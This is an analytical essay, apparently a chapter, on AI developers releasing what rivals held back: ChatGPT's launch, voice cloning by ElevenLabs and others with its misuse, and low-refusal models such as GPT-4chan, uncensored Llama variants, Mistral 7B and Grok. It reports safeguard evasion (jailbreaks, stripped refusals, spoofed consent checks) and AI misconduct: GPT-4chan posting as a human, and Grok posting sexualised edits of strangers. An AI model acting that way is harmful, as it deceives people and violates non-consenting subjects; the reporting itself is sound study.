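OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and expected little from it. Brockman said the company had to pay about 200 testers to use the chatbot before its release. Once he and his colleagues had GPT-4, they could see only GPT-3.5's flaws, and he said his "prediction error" was not realising that people would love it. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, now the chief research officer, recalled that perhaps five of the answers were acceptable. He said the doubt was about whether the world would respond to the product, not whether it would hurt anyone.

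OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Two months later, Roose reported more than 30 million users.

The team was much better at predicting what users would encounter. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 was already in use and that they "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". OpenAI staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave and found only kinds of unwanted output that GPT-3.5 also produced. In limited tests, the new model seemed somewhat more truthful and safer than others, so OpenAI applied the same standard as before. After the launch, people tricked ChatGPT into breaking its rules and writing malicious software. Leike and Agarwal said the team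 had known such tricks were possible. Schulman admitted, though, that he had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics.

However, even if OpenAI judged the risk to each user correctly, the total harm depends on the number of users. A fault that misleads one user in a thousand misleads 100 people out of 100,000 and 30,000 out of 30 million. The benefits grow too, so underestimating a product's popularity does not by itself turn a good release into a bad one. It can if success causes a harm that failure would not. In ChatGPT's case, that harm was the race among developers to copy it, which another chatbot as unpopular as BlenderBot would not have started.

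Because OpenAI misjudged how popular ChatGPT would be, it also misjudged how competitors would respond, a question Anthropic had considered several months earlier. This is close to the error that the unilateralist's curse requires. But OpenAI's leaders were already worried about rivals, and they might well have launched even sooner if they had expected a hit.

OpenAI's internal checks had little chance to correct the forecast. In the passage Willison quotes, The Atlantic reports that some safety staff did not realise the launch had happened. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board had learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal. Toner is not a neutral witness, because she had helped to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. But the choice to treat the launch as minor would explain why neither the board nor those staff were told.

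### The response in early 2023

Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The competing chatbots then arrived within a few weeks of one another.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 6 | Google announces Bard, which runs on a version of LaMDA |
| February 7 | Microsoft presents a chatbot for its Bing search engine |
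| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic launches Claude |
| March 16 | The Chinese company Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| March 21 | Google begins admitting the public to Bard |

Neuron Makers' *Code Red* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The hurry caused visible problems. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The Bing chatbot sometimes gave hostile or bizarre replies in long conversations, and ten days after presenting it, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

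Google's worry about its reputation proved well founded. Agarwal told Heaven that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect more of a search engine than of a playful chatbot.

Amodei said that once someone else had started the race, Anthropic could release its model. By the time it did, partners including the workspace company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months. In 2024 he told Perrigo of holding Claude back, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that the decision was not clear-cut. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later anyway, but that LaMDA still had too many problems at the time for people to accept it from Google.

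Waiting did not permanently exclude either company from competing. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, published three years after the launch, says that the lead in AI had changed many times since. Singh reports that Anthropic's founders have told investors they are prepared to hold back a release again. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow the most advanced AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

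### Did the early launch help?

OpenAI's staff have since defended early release as a way to learn. Chen argued that no amount of discussion about what users will want can replace letting them try the product, and that user feedback had become part of OpenAI's safety work. Turley thought the internal doubts about ChatGPT showed how badly people predict AI's effects.

The launch also made "large language model" a familiar term to the public and prompted calls to slow AI development, according to *ChatGPT turns 1 today* (Capelouto, 2023). Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. As in a staged release like GPT-2's, people had time with a weaker model, in this case more than three months, before GPT-4 arrived. But OpenAI had not planned the launch to prepare society, since its staff expected the research preview to attract at most 100,000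 people.

Critics of the launch object mainly to its effect on other developers. In remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, the institute's Sarah Myers West called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people would use or misuse them. In a 2023 paper, Toner and her co-authors contrasted Anthropic's delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused.

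The early launch shortened the period of restraint by only a few months, because OpenAI had already planned chatbots based on GPT-4 for early 2023. Those months were valuable if Google and Anthropic were using them to make their models safer. Anthropic was testing Claude. Google was at least collecting reactions to LaMDA, although its later rush to release Bard suggests it had not finished preparing a public product. ChatGPT did not end all restraint, since OpenAI still waited about six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it.

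### The five tests applied to ChatGPT

OpenAI and Anthropic professed similar aims. Altman had said that AI could bring enormous benefits or, at worst, kill everyone. Amodei had worked at OpenAI until late 2020, and said he left because he and the colleagues who went with him trusted one another and shared values, which implies some difference with those who stayed. Google's aims overlapped less because it had a search business to defend.

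OpenAI's estimation error concerned popularity and, through it, the race. On the ordinary risks of a chatbot, its forecast was reasonable.

OpenAI itself gained enormously from launching ChatGPT, although much of that gain came as a surprise. Altman was so uneasy about the hype that he asked Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users. OpenAI seems to have launched it for a smaller gain, which was to keep a rival from taking the attention before GPT-4.

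Amodei has compared his own choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company in that position could release first without misjudging the consequences. Sharing estimates, one of the remedies for the curse, would not be enough to prevent this, because each company would still gain by going first. But sharing estimates might have helped in November 2022 if OpenAI had learned that its rivals were waiting.

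OpenAI is not on record as rejecting its peers' reasons for holding back. Google explained its decision to its staff only after ChatGPT launched, and Anthropic had kept its debate internal. OpenAI did know the general argument against racing, since it had warned in its 2018 charter that competition in the late stages of AI development could leave too little time for safety.

Without ChatGPT, a popular general-purpose chatbot would probably have arrived two to four months later, judging by OpenAI's earlier plan and its rivals' launch dates. Whether the earlier arrival did more harm than good depends mostly on how much safety work the race displaced, and the companies have not published enough about their testing to establish that.

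## Who released voice cloning when larger firms would not?

In late 2022, while preparing to launch ChatGPT, OpenAI also built Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but held it back. Adobe, Microsoft and Meta have also demonstrated voice-cloning systems without selling them to the public. ElevenLabs, a start-up that had raised $2 million, opened a voice-cloning website to everyone in January 2023.

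### From twenty minutes of speech to three seconds

Adobe demonstrated VoCo in November 2016. A user edited the transcript of a recording, and the software changed the speech to match, adding words the speaker had never said. It needed about 20 minutes of the person's speech, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe prototypes 'Photoshop for audio'*. VoCo built new words by joining snippets of the recording, so the recording had to be long enough to contain the right sounds.

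Later systems need a shorter sample of a voice because they have already learned from thousands of other people how voices vary. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes VALL-E, which Microsoft trained on about 60,000 hours of English speech. VALL-E handles sound much as GPT-3 handles text, using codes from a fixed list in place of words. A program called a neural codec first converts the audio into these codes. It produces 600 for each second of speech, or 1,800 for a three-second sample.

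The model receives those codes, along with the pronunciation of the sample and of the new text, and predicts the codes that come next. Since the sequence begins with a particular person's voice, the most likely continuation is in the same voice. *VALL-E 2* (2024) notes that the continuation also keeps the speaker's emotion and the recording's background sound. The codec then turns the new codes back into audio. Nobody has to retrain the model for each new voice, so cloning one takes very little time. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) calls VALL-E the pioneer of this design and lists several later systems that use it.

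### What the larger firms held back

| System | Shown | Speech needed | Stated reason for holding back | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo | November 2016 | 20 minutes | None | Never on sale |
| Microsoft VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Impersonation | No public release |
| Meta Voicebox | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Misuse, without details | No public release |
| OpenAI Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Misuse of synthetic voices | Custom voices for approved customers only |
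| Microsoft VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 3 seconds | Impersonation | No public release |

VoCo is the weakest example of withholding, because Adobe showed it among experiments that might never become products and did not say it was keeping the software back for safety. Adam Finkelstein of Princeton, who helped develop it, told Princeton Engineering that VoCo raised the same questions about altered material that Photoshop had raised for photographs.

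Meta published a paper and samples for Voicebox but withheld the model and code out of concern about possible harm, though The Independent observed that it did not say which harms. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had withheld VALL-E over the same concern. Meta was not opposed to releasing models in general, since it had released its LLaMA language models to researchers a few months earlier, as The Stack pointed out.

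OpenAI withheld only the option for customers to supply a voice of their own. Voice Engine already powered the preset voices in ChatGPT and in the company's paid service for developers, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by FlowingData (2024). Dataconomy (2024) reports that a few partners could supply their own voices, including the health software company Dimagi and Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. That change would take time, which gave OpenAI a reason to delay.

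Most of these companies have since moved towards restricted access. Microsoft sells a service called personal voice to approved customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. OpenAI began offering custom voices to eligible customers on similar terms in December 2025. Meta instead bought PlayAI, the company behind PlayHT, one of the cloning services with the fewest checks, in July 2025.

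### ElevenLabs and 4chan

Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs to produce narration for books, videos and newsletters. The company opened its test version on January 23, 2023, according to Gizmodo, 18 days after Microsoft published its paper on VALL-E. Users could sign up quickly and clone a voice from a clean recording of just over a minute.

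By the following weekend, people on 4chan were sharing fake clips of celebrities. One clip had a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf*. Vice, which found the clips, could not prove that ElevenLabs' software had made them all, but one post containing many of them linked to the company's website. ElevenLabs acknowledged an "increasing number" of misuse cases without confirming any particular one. It said it could trace any clip to the account that made it.

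ElevenLabs then asked the public which limits to add. International Business Times quotes its three ideas, which were to demand payment details or identity documents, to make users prove their right to a voice by submitting a recording of a set text, or to close the cloning tool and check every request by hand. On February 1 it chose milder measures. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reports that free users could no longer create custom voices, that the company would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and that it would launch a tool to detect its own audio.

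Charging for cloning discouraged casual pranks and left a payment record, but it also suited ElevenLabs, which wanted subscribers. The company later required customers to read a set text before it would make its most accurate type of clone, but it didn't require this for the quick type. In early 2024 it began blocking clones of certain politicians' voices, which it calls "no-go voices". Investors valued the company at $1.1 billion in January 2024 and at $11 billion in February 2026.

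### Voice models that anyone can download

Others offered voice cloning before ElevenLabs. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, published imitations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump in April 2017 and soon let people clone their own voices. It argued that the technology was coming anyway and that the public should learn not to trust recordings. In 2019 Corentin Jemine, a student in Belgium, published free software that made a rough copy of a voice from five seconds of speech, using a method that Google researchers had described without releasing their code.

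James Betker, an American programmer, had serious doubts before he published a better model, Tortoise, in the spring of 2022. He released the weights and a detector for the model's output, but withheld details of how he had trained Tortoise. One reason he gave for the release was that if a hobbyist with a $15,000 computer could build such a model, any determined company or government could too. Gokaslan and Cohen had given a similar reason for publishing their copy of GPT-2.

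Free models then improved quickly. Coqui, a small German company, published XTTS in September 2023. Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning, gave away a model called Chatterbox in May 2025, and Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS, which clones a voice from three seconds of audio, in January 2026. Chatterbox marks its output with an inaudible watermark, but anyone who runs the code can delete that step. As with downloadable image generators, the developer cannot ban users because it does not see who is running the model.

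Microsoft is the clearest case of a developer that published a voice model and then tried to withdraw it. In August 2025 it released VibeVoice, which could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation in voices copied from short samples. In early September it disabled the project's code page, saying that people had used the tool in ways Microsoft had not intended. Users had already copied the code and the larger model, and the licence let them share both. In December Microsoft published a smaller version that had a fixed set of voices and left out the means of adding others.

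### How easily can someone clone a stranger's voice?

The American consumer group Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice cloning services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone one staff member's voice with each product, using existing recordings. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent the companies questions, which some did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

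| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user ticks a box | No obstacle |
| Resemble AI | The user must record live | Researchers played a recording aloud |
| Descript | The speaker must read a consent statement | Somewhat effective |

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports four failures. NBC Miami counts five because it includes the check at Resemble AI, which the researchers easily got around. Four of the companies required only a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported. Descript, which had the strongest check in the test, had bought Lyrebird, an earlier first mover, in 2019.

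NBC's report also noted that someone could fake the consent statement Descript relies on by using another company's cloning tool. A single careless seller can therefore undermine the precautions other companies take.

The test was small and measured only whether a researcher could make a clone. It used an ordinary staff member's voice, which would not trigger a block on celebrities, and did not examine how often companies catch abusers afterwards. In an April 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs for numbers the test had not covered, including how many attempts to clone a no-go voice it had stopped and how many had succeeded. The company's statement in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) described blocks on public figures, along with automated and human review, but gave no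 numbers. Hassan did not accuse ElevenLabs or the three other companies she wrote to of wrongdoing.

Some services have apparently changed little. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify. The advocacy group alleges that users can still clone a voice from as little as five seconds of audio without reading the script meant to verify them. No authority has ruled on these claims.

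### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. Paul Carpenter, a magician Kramer hired to make the recording, told NBC News that he used ElevenLabs and that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account after the calls went out. By then, its ban on custom voices for free users had been in force for almost a year.

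The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC also ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). The charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not recognised it, so the verdict may have had little to do with voice cloning.

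### What the fraud figures count

The FBI counted crimes involving AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints, and the losses came to $893 million. Most of those losses did not come from voice cloning, though senators and journalists have quoted the total when discussing it. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, according to SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), and much of that involved chatbots, fake videos and invented profiles. "Distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the total. Businesses lost another $30 million or more to AI-assisted impersonation of executives and suppliers, some of it by voice.

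These figures are probably too low, since victims can report the use of AI only when they notice it. In an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. However, some reports may blame AI wrongly. Criminals were impersonating grandchildren long before voice cloning, and a frightened person who hears sobbing on a bad line may later assume that a machine produced it.

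On a broader measure, Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026). That implies losses of about $1.2 billion in 2020. Losses had already reached $2.7 billion in 2023, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came before ElevenLabs had been open for a full year. Cloning may have contributed to the later growth, but it cannot explain most of the rise.

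Hassan's letter also describes two large thefts that predate ElevenLabs. A British energy company lost more than $240,000 in 2019 to someone imitating its manager's boss, and a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after hearing what sounded like a client. Well-funded criminals apparently had the technology already, and websites such as ElevenLabs made it available to people with no skill and a few dollars.

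### Voices restored

Cloning a voice from a short sample can matter a great deal to people who have lost their speech, because they can no longer record 20 minutes of audio. Doctors in Rhode Island used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young woman with a brain tumour from a video she had made for a school project. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose neurological disease had damaged her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 through a clone that ElevenLabs made from her old speeches. ElevenLabs gives free access to people with motor neurone disease and similar conditions.

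These patients do not need a service that is open to everyone. OpenAI helped one under restricted access, and having a hospital or charity vouch for a patient is more reliable than a ticked box. But a rule that every speaker must read a statement aloud would exclude some patients, so a strict service would have to make exceptions case by case. Open sale has mattered more for commercial work such as audiobooks and dubbing, where customers want results in minutes.

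### Did ElevenLabs correct an error?

ElevenLabs changed its rules nine days after opening the test version, which suggests that the amount of abuse surprised it. If it had expected the 4chan clips, it could have required payment from the start and avoided the bad publicity.

But the limits ElevenLabs chose left the main risk in place. In January 2023 it had itself suggested asking speakers to read a set text, yet two years later Consumer Reports could still clone a colleague's voice with the quick tool by ticking a box. By then the company had seen the celebrity clips and the Biden call, so ignorance no longer explains the choice. ElevenLabs probably either thought the convenience was worth the remaining abuse or did not want to lose customers to rivals with fewer checks. The payment rule and the no-go list protected the company from its most embarrassing cases at little cost in sales.

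Microsoft's treatment of VibeVoice looks more like correcting an error. The company saw misuse, withdrew the tool and removed the cloning feature from the next version. Giving up a free research project was easier for Microsoft than giving up its main product would have been for ElevenLabs.

### The five tests applied to ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs shared some of its peers' aims. It sold synthetic speech, as OpenAI did, and its terms banned fraud and impersonation. The two companies disagreed about how much convenience to give up to stop strangers from copying someone's voice.

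An estimation error probably affected ElevenLabs' launch, since the company had to improvise its limits. It is a poor explanation for later years, because by then ElevenLabs had better evidence of abuse than any of its peers.

Voice cloning helped turn a company with $2 million into one worth $11 billion. For Adobe, Microsoft or Meta, it would have been a small addition to an existing business that a scandal could damage.

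The reasons other developers gave for withholding voice cloning had little visible effect on ElevenLabs. Microsoft had warned of impersonation in a paper before the launch, and Meta and OpenAI explained their own restraint in 2023 and 2024, but ElevenLabs kept its quick cloning tool open. It added limits in response to abuse that the press had reported in the 4chan and New Hampshire cases. The larger firms had made only brief public statements, and there is no record that any of them approached ElevenLabs privately, as OpenAI did with Leahy.

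ElevenLabs probably made convincing, effortless cloning available several months to a year earlier than it would otherwise have been. Tortoise was already free but slow and awkward to install, and XTTS followed eight months after the ElevenLabs launch. The harm from those months seems to have been mostly harassment and hoaxes, since the Biden call came a year after the launch, when other tools could have produced it.

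## Why did some developers launch models with fewer refusals?

ElevenLabs sold a tool that larger firms were not selling. A developer can also withhold part of a public product by making a chatbot or image generator refuse certain requests. A competitor can then launch a similar model with fewer refusals by setting different rules, without any technical advance.

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, released an openly offensive model in 2022 as a prank. The programmer Eric Hartford published "uncensored" models in 2023 on principle, and the French start-up Mistral AI published a chat model with no moderation the same year. Elon Musk's company xAI went furthest. By January 2026, strangers could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it would post the edited images publicly.

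### What a refusal is

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the user asked. Developers teach models to refuse mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences and which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) calls this method a cornerstone of the later stages of training. Most developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, according to IBM's *What is LLM alignment?*, which traces these three goals to Anthropic in 2021. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when an answer would help the user hurt somebody.

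A company that runs a model on its own servers can give the model instructions before each conversation and add filters that check requests and answers. People who download the weights get neither unless they set them up themselves.

Large developers make their models refuse some requests because the output would be illegal or would help a user commit a crime, and because businesses are reluctant to buy a chatbot that might insult their customers. But a model has little information beyond the words of a request. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxic plant, so any rule will turn away some harmless people or help some dangerous ones. Early chatbots sometimes refused even to tell programmers how to "kill" a computer process.

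Fixing mistakes like that is uncontroversial, but developers disagree about requests that their competitors decline on purpose. They may disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all, as with erotica or a crude joke, or they may agree that it is harmful but expect different numbers of people to misuse it. The unilateralist's curse applies only to disagreements about consequences.

### Kilcher's prank

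Kilcher started with GPT-J, the free model from Leahy's group EleutherAI. He trained it on 3.3 million threads from Politically Incorrect, a board on the forum 4chan that is notorious for racism. EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to refuse anything, so he had no refusals to remove. He called the result GPT-4chan, let it post on 4chan, and published the weights on Hugging Face.

Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich condemned Kilcher in an open letter, which The Gradient (2022) dates to June 21. Liang and Reich (2022) said the model had made more than 30,000 posts without identifying itself as a bot. They accepted that a researcher might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but thought Kilcher's use of the model was unreasonable by any test. By July 5, 360 people had signed. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language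 model prank* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories' employers.

Kilcher described the release as "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He had already answered similar criticism on Hugging Face's message board, where he said he had twice asked one critic for "an actual, concrete instance of 'harm'" (Fortune, 2022).

His challenge was hard to meet, because readers of that forum could already find plenty of similar abuse written by people. But Liang and Reich objected mainly to the deception and the damage to professional standards, and neither objection depends on there being an identifiable victim. Shlegeris had made a similar argument about standards to Leahy in 2019, and Leahy had accepted it.

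*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, an online post, suggests the affair as a case study in the unilateralist's curse. It fits well in one respect, since thousands of people had the skill to retrain GPT-J and their restraint did not stop Kilcher. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote that if Kilcher had asked, the company would probably have tried to discourage him from letting the model post. Delangue cut off access to the weights, but only after more than 1,000 downloads.

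### Hartford's case for letting users decide

Many free chat models of 2023 were trained partly on ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals. Hartford published versions without those refusals and explained in *Uncensored Models* why he thought such models should exist.

He observed that ChatGPT's answers generally fitted American popular culture, American law and liberal or progressive politics, and argued that other groups should have their own models. He also defended uses that refusals can block, such as writing a novel with evil characters. His bluntest argument was that his toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants because he owns them, so a model running on his own computer should not argue with him.

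The analogy works well when the user bears the risk, but less well when someone else does. Cars are also among the most heavily regulated things most people own.

Hartford's argument about culture is stronger, since a company in San Francisco has no obvious authority over what a novelist in Lagos may write. But removing one culture's limits from a model does not give it another's. Hartford's answer was "composability", meaning that people who want to build their own limits need to start from a model without someone else's. That is a real use, but people who download the model do not have to add any limits.

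His dispute with OpenAI was therefore mostly about who should decide, and a better forecast of misuse would probably not have changed his mind. He told readers who opposed uncensored models altogether that they were probably on the wrong blog. He thought even Google knew these models were inevitable.

Hartford was right about that, at least about supply. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and found a growing number of models that people had altered to bypass safeguards. Hartford was soon one of many suppliers, though a count of repositories does not show how many people use the models or for what.

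### Mistral's missing safeguards

Mistral AI was a few months old when it published Mistral 7B in September 2023. It announced the model with only a download link for BitTorrent, a system in which users share files directly with one another, without a central host.

Mistral's release included a version trained to follow instructions. Paul Röttger, who researches language model safety, soon posted examples of what it would write, and 404 Media reported that it gave detailed instructions for murder. After Röttger's posts, Mistral added a note to its website. The company said this version had no moderation mechanism and described it as "a quick demonstration" of how easily people could adapt the underlying model.

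A critic whose remarks were reposted on Slashdot objected more to Mistral's silence about the model's lack of refusals than to the lack itself. The critic said that Mistral had either run no safety tests or not shared the results, and that if it meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. The complaint is fair because a business that built a product on the model in its first days might reasonably have assumed that it behaved like competing models.

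Two months before Mistral's release, Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, including both a chat version that refused many requests and a base version that hadn't been trained to refuse. A determined user could already get unmoderated text from Llama 2, so Mistral's release was a smaller change than it seemed and mainly saved people some effort.

Mistral AI's later conduct suggests that it disagreed with its peers more about where safeguards belong than about whether they matter. In November 2024 it began offering developers the filter it used in its own chatbot, Le Chat, which sorts text into nine categories. Its *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes safeguards around the whole system as critical. On this view, whoever runs a service should moderate it, which is a sensible division of labour between businesses but doesn't cover people who run the model privately.

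### Grok and the photographs

Musk founded xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of his rocket company) in 2023, after complaining that other developers were training their chatbots to be "woke". That November, it launched Grok as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

At first, fewer refusals mostly meant that models were freer to joke and to discuss politics. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company apologised and withdrew the instruction.

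Something similar happened with images. In August 2024 xAI gave Grok an image generator with few limits on pictures of politicians and celebrities. The generator was at first Flux, made by the creators of Stable Diffusion. A year later xAI added a "spicy" mode that produced nudity. Within days, a reporter at The Verge used it to make a video of Taylor Swift, which showed her topless even though the reporter hadn't asked for nudity.

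In December 2025 xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users, according to a lawsuit that the state of Virginia filed in November 2026. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Users needed only an account, whereas imitating a real person with Stable Diffusion had required an add-on file and a good graphics card.

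*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that most major developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images. The lawsuit also quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" mean someone is underage.

Assuming good intent makes sense when someone asks about a toxic plant, because most people who ask have harmless reasons, but much less sense when someone asks a model to undress a stranger in a photograph. Whatever the user intends, the stranger has not agreed, and the edited picture does harm as soon as it is public.

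### How many images?

The most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from December 29. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and scaled that count up to the full 4.6 million. Chance variation in a sample of that size gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but the true number could be lower, and the estimate covers a broader category of images.

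The group used the same method to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images of people of any age. Its definition of "sexualised" included images of people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the pictures would not have been illegal. The group also did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people and pictures of users that they edited themselves.

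The New York Times made a narrower estimate, counting only sexualised images of women. It estimated that these made up 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days. The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different kinds of images, and even the lower one amounts to more than 8,000 images an hour.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes (convincing fake images of real people), counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok's account over one day in early January. Five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

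Those websites show that xAI did not introduce the capability. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. This count is broad, since it includes leftover search results and pages that only advertise an undressing app beside a politician's portrait. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members online. They concluded that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. Grok offered the same capability for free on a social network used by hundreds of millions of people.

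### xAI's responses and the governments' cases

| Date | xAI and X | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | X warns users who make illegal content | |
| January 9 to 11 | Image tools on X limited to paying users | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok temporarily |
| Mid-January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothes | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
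| February 3 | | French police search X's Paris office |
| May 7 | | Paris prosecutors open a judicial investigation |
| July | xAI sues a user | |
| October 14 | | Ofcom moves towards a decision |
| November 23 | xAI says it acted promptly | Virginia and Oregon sue |
| December 1 | | New Mexico sues Musk and his companies |

X first placed the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It then restricted the image tools to subscribers. Like ElevenLabs' payment rule, this also brought in money, and Virginia's lawyers argued that it had merely made the abuse profitable.

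The mid-January block was the first measure aimed directly at the harm, but it was incomplete. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that xAI was slow to act when people openly shared ways around its limits. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images after being told that the subjects did not consent. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

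In July xAI again blamed users, this time in court. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026) reports that the company sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children. Suing a user may deter others, but a company can sue only after the images have been made.

Governments opened investigations quickly but have been slow to decide them. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its legal duties, and it also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The European Commission was still investigating in December.

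The French case is criminal. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that police searched X's office with help from Europol, the European police agency. Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20, and in May prosecutors asked investigating judges to place him, his companies and X's former chief executive under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The inquiry also covers X's algorithms. In late August one of the prosecutors, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

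Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Clubic reported that SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

According to Shultz and colleagues, American and British rules now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. X had published three annual reports on its service's risks without mentioning Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse imagery as a "low risk item".

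### Where xAI disagreed with its peers

xAI's general case for Grok resembles Hartford's. If the complaint is that other chatbots avoid certain jokes or political opinions, the disagreement is about values, and xAI was entitled to build a chatbot for people who share its own. Much the same is true of erotica about invented adults.

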